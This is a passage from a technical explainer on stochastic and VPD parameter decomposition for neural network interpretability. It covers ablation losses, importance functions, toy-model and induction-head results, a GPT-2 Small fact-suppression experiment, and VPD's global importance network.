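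The criterion can also be stricter than necessary, because researchers group subcomponents into mechanisms only after training. Suppose A and B, which cancel each other, belong to the same group. With a single shared mask m, the output would be 1 + m − m = 1 for any m, so the group would be unimportant. VPD masks A and B separately, so it has to treat both as important. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether this causes substantial problems in practice, and they suggest that future methods could do the grouping during training.

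### SPD's joint and layerwise losses

In the formulas for SPD's two losses, W1 to WL are the network's L weight matrices, and W′l is matrix l with its subcomponents multiplied by random masks. D measures the difference between two outputs, and N is the number of times SPD draws a new set of masks.

```
joint     = (1/N)  · sum over draws of
            D( f(x | W′1, W′2, ..., W′L),      f(x | W1, ..., WL) )

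layerwise = (1/LN) · sum over matrices l and draws of
            D( f(x | W1, ..., W′l, ..., WL),   f(x | W1, ..., WL) )
```

Bushnaq and colleagues found that drawing masks once per training step was enough. Their pseudocode draws masks for every matrix, runs the network with all the masks applied, and then runs it again for each matrix with only that matrix's masks applied. In the toy experiments, the loss from the joint run and the loss from the single-matrix runs each had a weight of 1.

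The layerwise loss masks only one matrix, but it still depends on the rest of the network. In an online discussion of SPD, a reader objected that a method working on one weight matrix at a time deals only with linear transformations, and so could find only a basis or the whole transformation. Bushnaq and colleagues replied that the joint loss replaces all the matrices at once, and that they didn't see how the objection would hold even without that loss. The masked matrix's output passes through any later nonlinearities before it affects the loss. If those nonlinearities treat some inputs differently from others, the loss can favour splitting the matrix into many subcomponents.

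SPD added the layerwise loss because the joint loss is noisy, since every subcomponent has a random mask in the same forward pass. In the cancelling pair, for example, the training signal for A depends on the random mask that B receives. The pair's joint squared error is (m_A − m_B)², and the derivative with respect to m_A is 2(m_A − m_B). If m_A is 0.5 and m_B is 0.8, the derivative is −0.6, and training raises A's importance. If m_B is 0.2 instead, the derivative is +0.6, and training lowers it.

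If B stays intact, the error is (m_A − 1)² and its derivative at m_A = 0.5 is always −1, so every draw correctly pushes A's importance up. In a real network, thousands of other masks can affect the signal about each subcomponent, so keeping the other matrices fixed could help much more.

### Does the layerwise loss change the optimum?

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that adding the layerwise loss should not substantially change the best solution. Setting r = 1 in the mask formula for every subcomponent outside one matrix makes those masks equal 1. If the subcomponents sum to the original weights, this turns a joint ablation into a layerwise one. So a decomposition that passes every permitted joint ablation also passes every layerwise one.

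This argument holds for a perfect decomposition, in which no permitted ablation changes the output. But the penalty on importance normally makes some error worth accepting, and the best compromise then depends on how much weight each kind of ablation receives.

For the cancelling pair, take p = 1 and a penalty coefficient of 0.05. If the joint loss has a weight of 2 and there is no layerwise loss, the total is lowest when both subcomponents have an importance of 0.85. If both losses have a weight of 1, it is lowest at 0.90. The optimum moves only slightly in this example, which fits the claim that the change should not be substantial.

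We can't drop the joint loss and train on the layerwise loss alone. On the redundant pair, the layerwise loss is 0 even if both subcomponents have an importance of 0. This solution also has the lowest possible penalty, so training would favour it even though it is wrong.

The argument also doesn't make the layerwise loss unnecessary. Layerwise ablations are special cases of joint ablation, but random joint masks almost never come close to them. In the VPD decomposition, each query matrix starts with 512 subcomponents. If all of them had an importance of 0, the chance of every mask in just one such matrix being above 0.9 would be 1 in 10^512. A separate loss is the only practical way to test what happens when most matrices are nearly intact.

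### Masking some of the layers

There are many ablations between masking one matrix and masking all of them. Christensen and Smith began using these intermediate ablations when they decomposed GPT-2 Small with only two training sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf.

Most of GPT-2 is unnecessary for these two sentences, so training on so little data can add new computation to the unused parts. For example, a few subcomponents in the last layer could write "golf" directly to the residual stream. The subcomponents that originally led to the answer would then look unnecessary, and training could lower their importance to 0. The resulting decomposition would be short and accurate on the two sentences, but would not describe how GPT-2 produces the answer. Christensen and Smith often saw a version of this, in which the last layer kept more active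 subcomponents than it should have needed while the other layers became very sparse. They expect the problem to be smaller with more data, because the added computation would cause large errors on other examples.

Their remedy is a pair of partial losses. Each one picks a random subset of the layers, masks only those, and leaves the original weights everywhere else:

```
partial = D( f(x | W′l for l in the subset, Wl for the rest),
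             f(x | W1, ..., WL) )
```

One version uses random masks, and the other sets each mask exactly to its importance value. If the subset leaves out the last layer, the shortcut that writes "golf" is missing, so the earlier layers have to supply the information. If the subset contains the last layer but not the earlier ones, the shortcut runs alongside GPT-2's original computation and may interfere with it.

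The ordinary layerwise loss also tests the second situation, by masking the matrices of the last layer one at a time. But it never masks several earlier matrices together while leaving the last layer intact. If those earlier matrices contain redundant parts, masking them one at a time could leave the output unchanged, whereas the partial loss can mask them all at once.

In theory, the strict criterion already covers partial ablations, since they are joint ablations with r = 1 in the other layers. The partial losses help because training can test only a tiny share of the permitted masks. Christensen and Smith gave each partial loss a weight of 10, compared with 0.1 for the joint and layerwise losses, so the partial losses dominated the training. They don't report a run without the partial losses, so it is unclear how much of the cheating those losses prevented.

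Setting the masks to the importance values also lets a cancelling pair pass the test, because it removes all the subcomponents with an importance of 0 at once. Christensen and Smith included a joint loss of this kind because random masks gave a noisier signal, and they say the fixed masks helped training converge. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues warn that training on such masks makes almost perfect reconstruction trivial to achieve without showing that the decomposition captures more of the model's computation. They measure the reconstruction error with these masks but leave it out of the training loss.

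### VPD's subset loss

VPD replaces SPD's two random losses with a single loss that masks k randomly chosen matrices at each token position. k is drawn uniformly from 1 to 24, so on average VPD masks a single matrix at one position in 24, and all 24 matrices together just as often. This loss needs one forward pass, whereas the layerwise loss needs one for every matrix.

If VPD tossed a coin for each matrix instead of drawing k first, the number of masked matrices would nearly always be close to 12. VPD would mask exactly one matrix at only about one position in 700,000.

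The method also suits both redundant pairs and pairs that cancel. For two subcomponents in different matrices, VPD masks both matrices at about 35% of positions, exactly one at another 35%, and neither at the remaining 31% or so. Positions with both matrices masked can reveal redundancy, and positions with only one masked give the clearest signal about cancellation.

Masking one matrix at a position still differs slightly from SPD's layerwise ablation, because VPD chooses the matrices separately for each position and attention carries information between positions. A token with a single masked matrix can receive information from earlier tokens at which many matrices were masked. This makes the ablations more varied but brings back some of the noise that the layerwise loss avoided.

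The general formula for VPD's adversarial loss masks all the matrices, but the training details for the four-layer model list random subsets for that loss as well.

### Evidence for combining them

In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues say that SPD worked better with the joint and layerwise losses together than with either one alone. They attribute this to the ablations being more structurally varied, whereas the SPD paper justified the layerwise loss by the noise in the joint one. Both explanations could be right. Every experiment reported in the SPD paper uses both losses, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

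The VPD team also says, again without giving numbers, that masking random subsets of the matrices made training converge better than masking all of them every time. The examples above show that each loss covers cases the other misses or tests weakly, but they can't show how common such cases are in a trained language model.

One result from the finished VPD decomposition suggests that removing many parts together is still the harder test. The original four-layer model has a next-token cross-entropy loss of 2.71. With random masks, the loss is 2.84. If researchers remove every subcomponent with an importance of 0 and keep the rest at full strength, the loss is 2.94. Redundancy could explain the difference, because removing redundant parts does the most damage when they are all removed at once. But many small, separate effects could also add up to the same difference, and the two losses alone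 aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

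## What can a layerwise importance function see, and what has it found?

SPD's ablation masks depend on the importance of each subcomponent, which SPD predicts from a single number, the subcomponent's inner activation. This works well on toy networks. But a subcomponent's importance can also depend on other subcomponents, in other layers or at other token positions, and its inner activation may carry no information about them.

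### From inner activation to mask

In SPD, every subcomponent has its own importance function, a tiny MLP that shares no weights with the others. If x is the vector that enters the weight matrix in the unablated target model, the function computes:

```
h = V · x                                        inner activation
z = w_out · GELU(w_in h + b_in) + b_out          small MLP
g = 0 if z < 0;  z if 0 ≤ z ≤ 1;  1 if z > 1     hard sigmoid
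```

GELU is a smooth activation function similar to ReLU. In most of the SPD experiments the MLP has 16 hidden neurons, so each function has 49 trainable parameters: 16 input weights, 16 biases, 16 output weights and one output bias. For the deepest toy network, Bushnaq and colleagues used 128 hidden neurons, or 385 parameters per function.

Two hidden neurons are enough to show what such a function can do. Take

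z = GELU(10h − 2) + GELU(−10h − 2)

At h = 0, z is about −0.09, so g = 0. At h = 0.5 and h = −0.5, z is about 3, so g = 1. At h = 0.25, g is about 0.35. The function gives the subcomponent low importance when its inner activation is near 0 and high importance when the activation is strongly positive or strongly negative. Without the hidden layer, z would be a straight line in h, so it couldn't be high at both ends and low in the middle. Lee Sharkey, one of SPD's developers, called the function "a slightly fancy threshold" in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*. He said that it could have any architecture, but that a single network predicting every importance value from the model's input would have been very large.

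An ordinary sigmoid approaches 0 and 1 without reaching them. The hard sigmoid can return exactly 0, which allows complete ablation, or exactly 1, which allows none. But it is flat wherever it returns 0 or 1, so a function stuck there would receive no training signal. SPD therefore gave the flat parts a slope of 0.01, but this allowed negative masks, which later turned out to be harmful.

The next step is the random mask, m = g + (1 − g)r. SPD draws r independently of g, so the mask is random but still changes smoothly with g. A small increase in g raises m by (1 − r) times that increase. This allows backpropagation of the output error through the mask to the weights of the importance function.

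Suppose the network needs a subcomponent at full strength and the output error is (1 − m)². With g = 0.5 and r = 0.4, the mask m is 0.7. The derivative of the error is −0.6 with respect to the mask, and −0.6 × 0.6 = −0.36 with respect to g. Raising g would reduce the error, so training adjusts the function to return a higher value for inner activations like this one. If the network doesn't use the subcomponent, the error doesn't depend on the mask, so only the importance penalty acts on g.

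Averaged over r, the error for the needed subcomponent is (1 − g)²/3. With p = 1 and a penalty coefficient β, the total (1 − g)²/3 + βg is lowest at g = 1 − 1.5β, or 0.925 if β = 0.05. So even a subcomponent that the network fully needs can get an importance slightly below 1. Bushnaq and colleagues saw some of this shrinkage but don't think it matters much, since an importance of 0.95 only permits an ablation of up to 5%.

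### Results on toy models

The SPD team tested the method on toy networks whose correct decomposition they could largely work out in advance. The simplest ones reconstruct their inputs by computing ReLU(WᵀWx + b), and include the network from the first section that compresses five features into two dimensions. The correct decomposition of W in these networks has one subcomponent per column.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared each column with the subcomponent closest to it in direction. The direction score below is the average cosine similarity, and the length ratio is the subcomponent's length divided by the column's. Both should be 1.

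| Toy network | Direction score | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with an added identity matrix | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with an added identity matrix | 1.000 | 1.031 |

APD's length ratio on the first two networks was only about 0.9. The other two networks have an identity matrix between compression and reconstruction that passes its input on unchanged, which tests whether the method splits a matrix more finely than the network uses it. SPD kept only two subcomponents for the 2-by-2 identity matrix, although five features pass through it. Both subcomponents were important on almost every input. APD failed on these networks.

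A harder toy network has one MLP layer with 50 neurons and learns to compute x + ReLU(x) separately for each of 100 features. SPD split the MLP's input matrix into 100 subcomponents, one per feature. When Bushnaq and colleagues switched on a single feature, only its own subcomponent became important. SPD split the output matrix into 50 subcomponents that were generally important together, whichever feature was present, so the team treats them as one large part. APD had divided the output matrix by feature instead, which the team blames on a poor choice of the number of active components. SPD has no such setting, but its results still depended on the penalty coefficient, and importance values fell far below 1 when the team set it too high.

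This network is a weaker test than it first seemed. Later work argued that it probably doesn't compute more functions than it has neurons in the way its designers intended, and one of SPD's developers agreed in an online discussion that this makes it less useful.

Two other networks spread the same task over several layers. One has 50 neurons split between two MLP layers, and the other has 51 neurons split between three layers and handles 102 features. In both, SPD found a subcomponent for every feature in each layer's input matrix, and the output matrices again behaved as one large part, now spanning all the layers. APD had struggled with more than two layers.

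These results were less clean and varied with the random starting point of training. In the two-layer network, the subcomponents' contributions through individual neurons were slightly larger than those of the original weights, and Bushnaq and colleagues could not explain why. The *SPD paper report*, a set of charts that accompanies the experiments, shows many importance values slightly above 0 in the three-layer network. Counting every value above 0 as important therefore overstates how many subcomponents matter there, and later versions of the code use a higher cut-off, such as 0.1.

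The cross-layer networks show that SPD can find mechanisms that span layers. But estimating importance in these networks hardly requires information from other layers, so the results don't show that a function can do without it in general. Each layer supplies a different share of the answer for a feature, so one layer can't substitute for another. When the feature is present, its subcomponents in all the layers matter, and each subcomponent's inner activation indicates that the feature is present.

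The compression networks suit a layerwise importance function even better. *Making Sense of Parameter Space Decomposition* explains that each subcomponent of the second matrix reads one compressed feature and writes to one output. With a mask m, that output is ReLU(mh + b), where h is the subcomponent's inner activation and b is a fixed bias. These two values are enough to determine whether masking changes the output.

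Bushnaq and colleagues expected other models to need importance functions that take more than one number as input. They said a function might need information from later layers. If so, importance values calculated one layer at a time would make some subcomponents active unnecessarily.

### What one number leaves out

A subcomponent can be unimportant because the activations contain nothing for it to read, or because later parts of the network ignore or erase what it writes. In the first case, its inner activation is 0 and it contributes nothing under any mask, so SPD's function has all the information it needs. In the second case, the inner activation doesn't directly show what later parts will do. It helps only if they tend to treat the outputs of strong and weak activations differently.

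In the example with u and c, the subcomponent's inner activation may be the same on all 100 inputs with u = 1, although the output depends on the subcomponent for only 10 of them. SPD's function then has to give all 100 inputs the same importance. Because the 10 require an importance of 1, the other 90 get 1 as well.

Training may reach a worse solution. A higher g reduces the error on only 10 inputs but adds to the penalty on all 100. The figures below assume squared error and p = 1, as before, and show the values that minimize total loss.

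| Penalty coefficient | Function that reads only h | Function that also reads c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.85 on all 100 | 0.985 on the 10, 0 on the 90 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 on all 100 | 0.925 on the 10, 0 on the 90 |
| 0.07 | 0 on all 100 | 0.895 on the 10, 0 on the 90 |

So a function with too little information can overrate a subcomponent on some inputs and underrate it on others. At a coefficient of 0.07, the subcomponent disappears from the explanation, even though the network needs it on 10 inputs. In practice, training can also change the read vectors, which might produce a different split of the matrix that avoids the problem.

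Redundancy causes a similar difficulty. Suppose subcomponents A and B can each produce the right output alone, but are active on different inputs:

| Input | A's inner activation | B's inner activation | What the output needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Either A or B |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | B |

A's function receives the value 1 on both input 1 and input 2, so it must return the same importance for both. That importance is 1, because A is needed on input 1. B's function likewise returns 1 on inputs 2 and 3. Together, the two functions mark four cases as important, but three would be enough, because B could have an importance of 0 on input 2 while A stays in place.

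The waste grows if both subcomponents are usually active together. Suppose that, of 100 inputs, 80 are like input 2 and 10 are like each of the others. The separate functions then mark 180 cases as important, although 100 would be enough. B's function could avoid this by taking both A's and B's inner activations as input and returning 0 whenever both subcomponents are active.

### Would the whole input vector be enough?

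A layerwise function could take the whole vector x entering the matrix as input, rather than reducing it to one number. That vector determines every inner activation in the matrix. If A and B belong to the same matrix, B's function could then depend on whether A is active, and three important cases would be enough.

The answer for subcomponents in different layers depends on the network's design. The explanation below is based on reasoning about which vectors contain which information, not on experiments.

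In a plain feed-forward network, each layer takes only the output of the layer before it. The vector entering a matrix therefore determines everything that happens afterwards, including how the output would respond to any mask on that matrix or a later one. In the example with u and c, the network calculates both numbers from the same input vector, so a function that reads this vector could in principle calculate c too. Reading later layers would add no new information, but it could make the task much easier. Without them, the function has to reproduce whatever later computation determines whether the subcomponent matters, which a small MLP may not be able to do.

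The shortest explanation can depend on how earlier layers produced the input vector, which can't be determined from the vector alone. Suppose two subcomponents of one matrix, B1 and B2, can replace each other. B1 reads the first number of the incoming vector and B2 reads the second. The vector is (1, 1) for two network inputs, P and Q. For P, the earlier layers need three subcomponents to produce the first number and one to produce the second. For Q, they need one for the first and three for the second.

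The shortest explanation keeps B2 for P and B1 for Q, plus one earlier subcomponent for each, for a total of four. But the vector is the same for P and Q, so a function that takes only this vector as input must give the same output for both. If it keeps B1, the earlier layers have to supply the first number on both inputs, and the total rises to six, with four for P and two for Q.

The gaps are larger in a transformer, because attention can later combine the vector at one position with vectors from other positions. In the example with u and c, an earlier token could supply c, and the vector at the subcomponent's position might then contain no information about c.

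A subcomponent's importance at one token can also depend on later tokens. In most language models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at the word "bank" is the same whatever text follows. But a subcomponent of the value matrix at that position can be important if a later token attends to "bank", and is unimportant if none does. A function that takes only the vector at "bank" as input must give the same answer in both cases.

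Some matrices also don't take their input directly from the residual stream. The query, key and value matrices and the MLP's input matrix do, but the attention output matrix takes what the heads have collected from the tokens they attend to. Suppose a head has collected the information that the next word is "golf", and an earlier layer has already written "golf" to the residual stream. The output matrix's contribution might be redundant, but its input needn't show that the earlier layer has already written the word.

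The MLP's output matrix takes the MLP's hidden neurons as input. This is less of a problem if those neurons preserve most of the information in the stream, which is plausible when there are many of them. The four-layer VPD model, for example, computes 3,072 hidden neurons from 768 numbers.

The matrices that read the residual stream usually receive a rescaled copy that doesn't preserve the original vector's length. That length can affect importance, because a contribution of a given size changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one.

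A function that read the residual stream vectors at every position would avoid most of these problems. Apart from the missing length, these vectors determine everything later in the transformer, just as a single vector does in a feed-forward network. The function would still lack information about how earlier layers produced these vectors.

### Adding attention across tokens

Christensen and Smith built a function that takes in all the token positions, but still only the input to one matrix. In their sentence about the river bank and the bank manager, the two occurrences of "bank" should be able to differ in importance. But an MLP that processes each position separately must give them the same importance if their vectors are the same.

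They note that the problem is most serious for the matrices that carry content between tokens, since a head may attend to one copy much more than to the other. The problem doesn't necessarily arise for query and key matrices if the model adds position information to their input vectors, because the two copies then differ slightly. Some models, including the VPD one, add this information only after applying the query and key matrices, so the input vectors don't directly contain it.

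Their solution gives each matrix's importance function a small attention layer with a single head. For position n, it calculates:

```
weight of token j  =  softmax over j of (q_n · k_j + r_nj) / √d
mix_n              =  sum over j of (weight of token j) · v_j
g_n                =  hard sigmoid( MLP( mix_n joined to x_n ) )
```

The vectors q, k and v belong to the importance function, not to the target model. The learned number r_nj depends on how far apart the two tokens are. Christensen and Smith also add position information to v and to the copy of x_n that goes into the final step. All the subcomponents of a matrix share the attention layer, but each still has its own MLP.

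The two occurrences of "bank" have the same q but different distances to the other words, so they can produce different mixes and different importance values. Because the formula does not exclude later tokens, "manager" can affect both.

The query, key and value matrices of a layer normally read the same residual stream, so an importance function that reads a value matrix's input at every position could in principle compute where that layer's heads will attend. For example, it could learn that "manager" attends to the second "bank" without reading any other matrix's input. An importance function for the attention output matrix still has no access to the residual stream, even if it reads that matrix's input at every position.

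### A test with a known circuit

Christensen and Smith first applied their function to a small transformer with two layers, one attention head in each and no MLPs. The network reads 64 tokens in the pattern "… s m … s", where the special token s occurs at a random place and again at the end. It has to predict m, the token that followed s the first time.

The task requires a circuit called an induction head. In the first layer, m attends to the s before it and records that it follows s. In the second layer, the final s attends to m and copies m's identity. Christensen and Smith gave each matrix 100 subcomponents. The table shows the average number active at each kind of position and the number of different subcomponents the whole decomposition used.

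| Matrix | First s | m | Final s | Other tokens | Different subcomponents used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, query | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 1 |
| First layer, key | 1.000 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.183 | 1 |
| First layer, value | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1 |
| Second layer, query | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1 |
| Second layer, key | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1 |
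| Second layer, value | 0.000 | 5.053 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 11 |

The pattern matches the expected circuit almost exactly. In the first layer, the query matters at m, and the key and value matter at the first s. In the second layer, the query matters at the final s, and the key and value matter at m. Christensen and Smith think the second value matrix needs 11 subcomponents because it has to carry the identity of m, which can be any of 128 tokens, and a single direction can't distinguish that many.

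They also examined what some of the subcomponents do. The subcomponent in the first key matrix aligns each token with the position after it, so m can find the token just before it. When they removed the position information from the query at m, m's attention to the first s fell from 1.0 to 0.0941.

The first row of the table is the best evidence that reading other tokens made a difference to the importance function. The token m is an ordinary token at a random position, and in the first layer its vector contains only its identity and perhaps its position, neither of which distinguishes it from the other ordinary tokens. Yet the query subcomponent is important almost only at m, so the importance function must have used the neighbouring s, which a function reading only m's vector could not have done.

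The first value matrix's subcomponent matters at the first s and not at the last, as with the two copies of "bank". This is weaker evidence, because the last s is always at the end of the sequence and position alone could tell them apart.

The decomposed network's output was very close to the original's, with a reconstruction loss of about 0.0001 whether Christensen and Smith replaced all the matrices at once or one at a time. Its attention patterns matched much less evenly, diverging from the original's by 0.002 in the second layer but 0.385 in the first. If the original head put all its attention on one token, a divergence of 0.385 would mean the decomposed head put only about 68% there.

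They don't explain the difference. Training counted errors only at the final token, so little pushed the decomposition to reproduce attention patterns at positions that don't affect the answer. If a position has no active query subcomponent, its attention becomes uniform. That could account for the mismatch in the first layer, but it should affect the second layer too, unless attention there was already close to uniform at the irrelevant positions. The averages don't show whether the mismatch includes m, the one position where the circuit needs first-layer attention.

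Christensen and Smith compared SPD with a standard method that simplifies matrices by repeatedly removing the least damaging rank-one piece, and found that SPD needed fewer pieces for the same output. They measured the speed of importance functions that read one number, one vector or all the tokens, but didn't compare their accuracy.

### Two sentences in GPT-2 Small

In Christensen and Smith's experiment on GPT-2 Small, each importance function read the whole vector at its own token position through an MLP with 64 hidden neurons, without the attention layer. Christensen and Smith trained for 20,000 steps on only the two sentences about Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods, and relied mainly on the partial losses to limit cheating.

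Only 96 subcomponents remained active, which the paper describes as a 99% reduction in size from the whole model. It warns that this exaggerates the saving in attention, because a head with no active query or key subcomponents still works, but spreads its attention evenly over the tokens. For this reason, the paper doesn't compare the size of its result with those of pruning methods.

Three of the active subcomponents, all in the first layer's MLP, were each active for only one of the athletes. Two responded to parts of Kobe Bryant's name, the tokens "obe" and "Bryant", and one responded to "Woods". Suppressing one athlete's subcomponents in the original GPT-2 made the correct sport much less likely for that athlete, with little effect on the other athlete or on a set of 100 unrelated facts.

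Christensen and Smith had to suppress directions for both of Kobe Bryant's names to get the largest effect. They suggest that this is because "Kobe" is enough to evoke basketball, whereas "Tiger" usually isn't a person's name. The edit also worked only from athlete to sport. After they suppressed the link from Woods to golf, the model could still name Tiger Woods when they asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

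The suppression was not the same as setting a subcomponent's mask to 0. It removed everything the original matrix maps from the subcomponent's read direction to its write direction, including what other subcomponents contribute to that mapping. The 2-by-2 matrix from the first section shows the difference:

```
Original        Mask of 0        Suppression
[ 3  1 ]        [ 2  0 ]         [  1.5  −0.5 ]
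[ 1  1 ]        [ 0  0 ]         [ −0.5  −0.5 ]
```

Here the subcomponent has U = (1, 1) and V = (1, 1). A mask of 0 subtracts 1 from every entry, while suppression subtracts 1.5. So the experiment shows that the method found directions that matter for the two facts, but it doesn't directly test the importance values.

Christensen and Smith take the result as a sign that GPT-2 links the athletes to their sports as early as the first MLP layer. Earlier research had placed such facts nearer the middle of the model. When they removed the MLP layer where editing works best, the model still gave the right answer. They consider this conclusive evidence that a layer can be a good place to edit a fact even if it doesn't store that fact, but later layers might have made up for the loss, an effect called self-repair.

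The experiment provides little evidence about how well a layerwise function predicts importance in a language model. The two sentences contain only about 15 tokens, and a function with hundreds of inputs could easily learn a separate answer for each one. With millions of tokens, it would have to learn a general rule, and the missing information from other positions and layers would matter more.

The scope of the decomposition is also unclear. Christensen and Smith compare their 96 subcomponents with the whole model, but Bushnaq and colleagues say in the VPD paper that the decomposition covers a single layer, and elsewhere that it covers parts of the model. They also note that no application of SPD before VPD had checked whether the output is preserved when an adversary chooses the masks. An importance function that wrongly rated some subcomponents as unimportant could therefore have passed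 every test in these experiments.

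## How does a global importance function work, and does it do better?

VPD predicts importance with a single network. Its input is the activations entering all 24 decomposed matrices at every token position, and it scores all 38,912 subcomponents together. It therefore has information about other layers and tokens that a layerwise function can lack. It is harder to establish whether this improves its predictions, because much else in the method changed at the same time.

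### From many small functions to one large one

The developers tried several designs between SPD's tiny MLPs and this network. Bushnaq and colleagues credit team member Oliver Clive-Griffin with a "shared MLP", a "global shared MLP" and a "vector gate MLP", and Lee Sharkey with the first implementation of a global function. They don't describe these designs, so the table gives the most likely reading of the names, based partly on the project's code from January 2026, which had separate modes for layerwise and global functions.

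| Design | What it reads | What one function covers |
|---|---|---|
| SPD's MLP | One inner activation | One subcomponent |
| Vector gate MLP | The whole vector entering one matrix | One subcomponent |
| Shared MLP | The whole vector entering one matrix | All subcomponents of that matrix |
| Global shared MLP | The vectors entering all matrices, at one position | All subcomponents |
| VPD's transformer | The vectors entering all matrices, at all positions | All subcomponents |

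If 50 subcomponents matter only in computer code, 50 separate importance functions each have to learn to recognise code, while a shared function can learn it once. But sharing a function doesn't by itself give it more input, so a shared MLP for a single matrix is still layerwise.

A global MLP can use activations from later layers, but only at its own token position. An importance function has to combine activations from several positions to detect whether a later token attends to the current one, and a transformer can do this through attention.

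### Inside VPD's importance function

The target model first processes the text with its weights intact. The importance function then computes:

```
x_l = input to matrix l, divided by its root mean square     (l = 1 to 24)
z   = W_in · [x_1, x_2, ..., x_24] + b_in                    27,648 → 2,048 numbers
repeat 8 times:
    z = z + attention(z), over all token positions
    z = z + MLP(z)
g   = hard sigmoid( W_out · z + b_out )                      2,048 → 38,912 numbers
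```

In each layer of the target model, five of the six matrices take in 768 numbers and the MLP's output matrix takes in 3,072. That makes 6,912 numbers per layer and 27,648 for all four layers. In each layer, the query, key and value matrices take in the same vector, so 6,144 of the 27,648 numbers are repeats.

The root mean square is the square root of the average squared entry. For the vector (3, 4) it is about 3.54, and dividing by it gives the function (0.85, 1.13). The vector (6, 8) gives the same result, so this division discards the vector's length. The function may be able to recover some lengths from its other inputs. For example, the MLP's hidden activations depend entirely on the vector entering the MLP's first matrix, and the function also receives that vector.

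The next step compresses the 27,648 numbers to 2,048, each a weighted sum of all of them. SPD's functions always received the exact inner activation of the subcomponent they rated. VPD's function can reproduce some inner activations exactly, but not all of them, because 2,048 sums can't encode 10,000 independent values. A global function can therefore have much more information about the rest of the network but a less precise value for the one number that SPD's functions used. Bushnaq and colleagues say they make the function's internal vectors wider than the target model's because the vectors have to accommodate all of the model's activations.

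Eight transformer layers with 16 attention heads each then process the compressed vectors. Attention runs in both directions, so each position can draw on earlier and later tokens. The last step produces one number from 0 to 1 for each subcomponent. The function has about 540 million parameters, roughly eight times as many as the target model.

### Why it can read later layers and later tokens

The importance function can use later tokens, unlike a language model generating text, which has to predict each token before the later ones exist. The function runs after the target model has processed the whole text, and its values only set the masks for another forward pass.

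Later activations are useful because importance depends on what later layers do. In the example with u and c, the next layer computes ReLU(u + c − 1), and the subcomponent that writes u matters only if this neuron is active. The importance can be 0 when the neuron's value is 0, but has to be 1 when the value is 1. A function that reads the input to the next MLP's output matrix receives this value directly, so it doesn't need to identify c or learn how c combines with u.

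Because the global importance function reads later tokens, each importance value applies to a token within a particular complete text. A subcomponent may matter at that token only because of the text that follows, as in the earlier example with "bank". The value also doesn't show which prediction needs the subcomponent, since the reconstruction loss covers the predictions at every position.

### Repairing the leaky sigmoid

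A plain hard sigmoid gives no training signal on its flat parts, so SPD and VPD both use two modified versions, one for the masks and one for the importance penalty.

The masks need a training signal below 0, so a subcomponent with an importance of 0 can become important again. The penalty needs one above 1, so it can still push very high values down. The *SPD paper report* explains that the penalty can't use the version with a slope below 0, because if importance could become negative there, training would no longer push the values to be sparse.

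Here z is the number that the importance function produces before the sigmoid:

| z | Mask floor in SPD | Mask floor in VPD | Value used in the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | −0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.02 |

In SPD, a z of −20 allowed masks as low as −0.2, which subtract a fifth of the subcomponent's normal contribution instead of removing it. The penalty still treated the subcomponent's importance as 0, so it didn't discourage this reversed contribution. Bushnaq and colleagues found that negative masks made training unstable.

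When the sigmoid's input z is negative, VPD sets the importance g to exactly 0 in the forward pass. In the backward pass, it uses a slope of 0.01 instead of 0 if a higher importance would reduce the loss. This is called a straight-through estimator. For example, if the derivative of the loss with respect to g is −0.36, the derivative with respect to z is −0.0036, and training slowly raises z. If the derivative with respect to g is +0.36, the derivative with respect to z is 0. Without this exception, training could keep lowering z without limit, even though g was already 0.

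In the SPD paper, subcomponents split into spurious extra pieces when the importance penalty was too strong. The new sigmoid largely eliminates this splitting. The same repair works for a layerwise importance function, because the error was unrelated to how much of the network the function read. Comparing SPD's published results with VPD's therefore partly measures the effect of fixing the sigmoid.

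### Results on the four-layer model

Bushnaq and colleagues count a subcomponent as in use if its average importance is above one millionth. VPD kept 9,972 subcomponents by that measure.

| Layer | Subcomponents at the start | In use after training | Average number important per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| Second | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| Third | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
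| Fourth | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

An average position needs about 205 subcomponents, or 2% of those in use. Rebuilding the 24 matrices exactly, regardless of the input, could take up to 768 rank-one pieces per matrix, or 18,432 in total. If the importance values are right, 205 is a large reduction.

The second layer's query matrix uses only 15 of its 512 subcomponents, and its key matrix uses 48. One query subcomponent is important at 96.7% of positions and one key subcomponent at 99.8%. Together they direct attention to recent tokens. An importance function that always returned 1 for these two would rarely be wrong, so for them it makes little difference how much of the network the function takes as input. The input matters more for the many subcomponents that are important only occasionally.

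In the four-layer model, the last layer accounts for 45% of the important subcomponents. When Christensen and Smith decomposed GPT-2 on two sentences, an overly active last layer was a sign that new shortcuts had replaced the model's own computation. In the four-layer model, though, the last layer's share could be high because that layer has to prepare the prediction for every possible next token.

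The number of subcomponents in use doesn't seem to depend on how many VPD starts with. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many, and each time 6,500 to 7,000 activated at least once per million tokens (a different cut-off from the one in the table). Sparsity and reconstruction also stayed about the same. If VPD were shortening its explanations by using ever narrower subcomponents, the number in use should have grown with the starting number, as it did for transcoders.

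The next table shows the decomposed model's cross-entropy on text under different masks, with the remainder matrices left out throughout. Lower cross-entropy means better prediction.

| Masks | Cross-entropy | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All masks at 1 | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks above the importance values | 2.84 | 26.9% |
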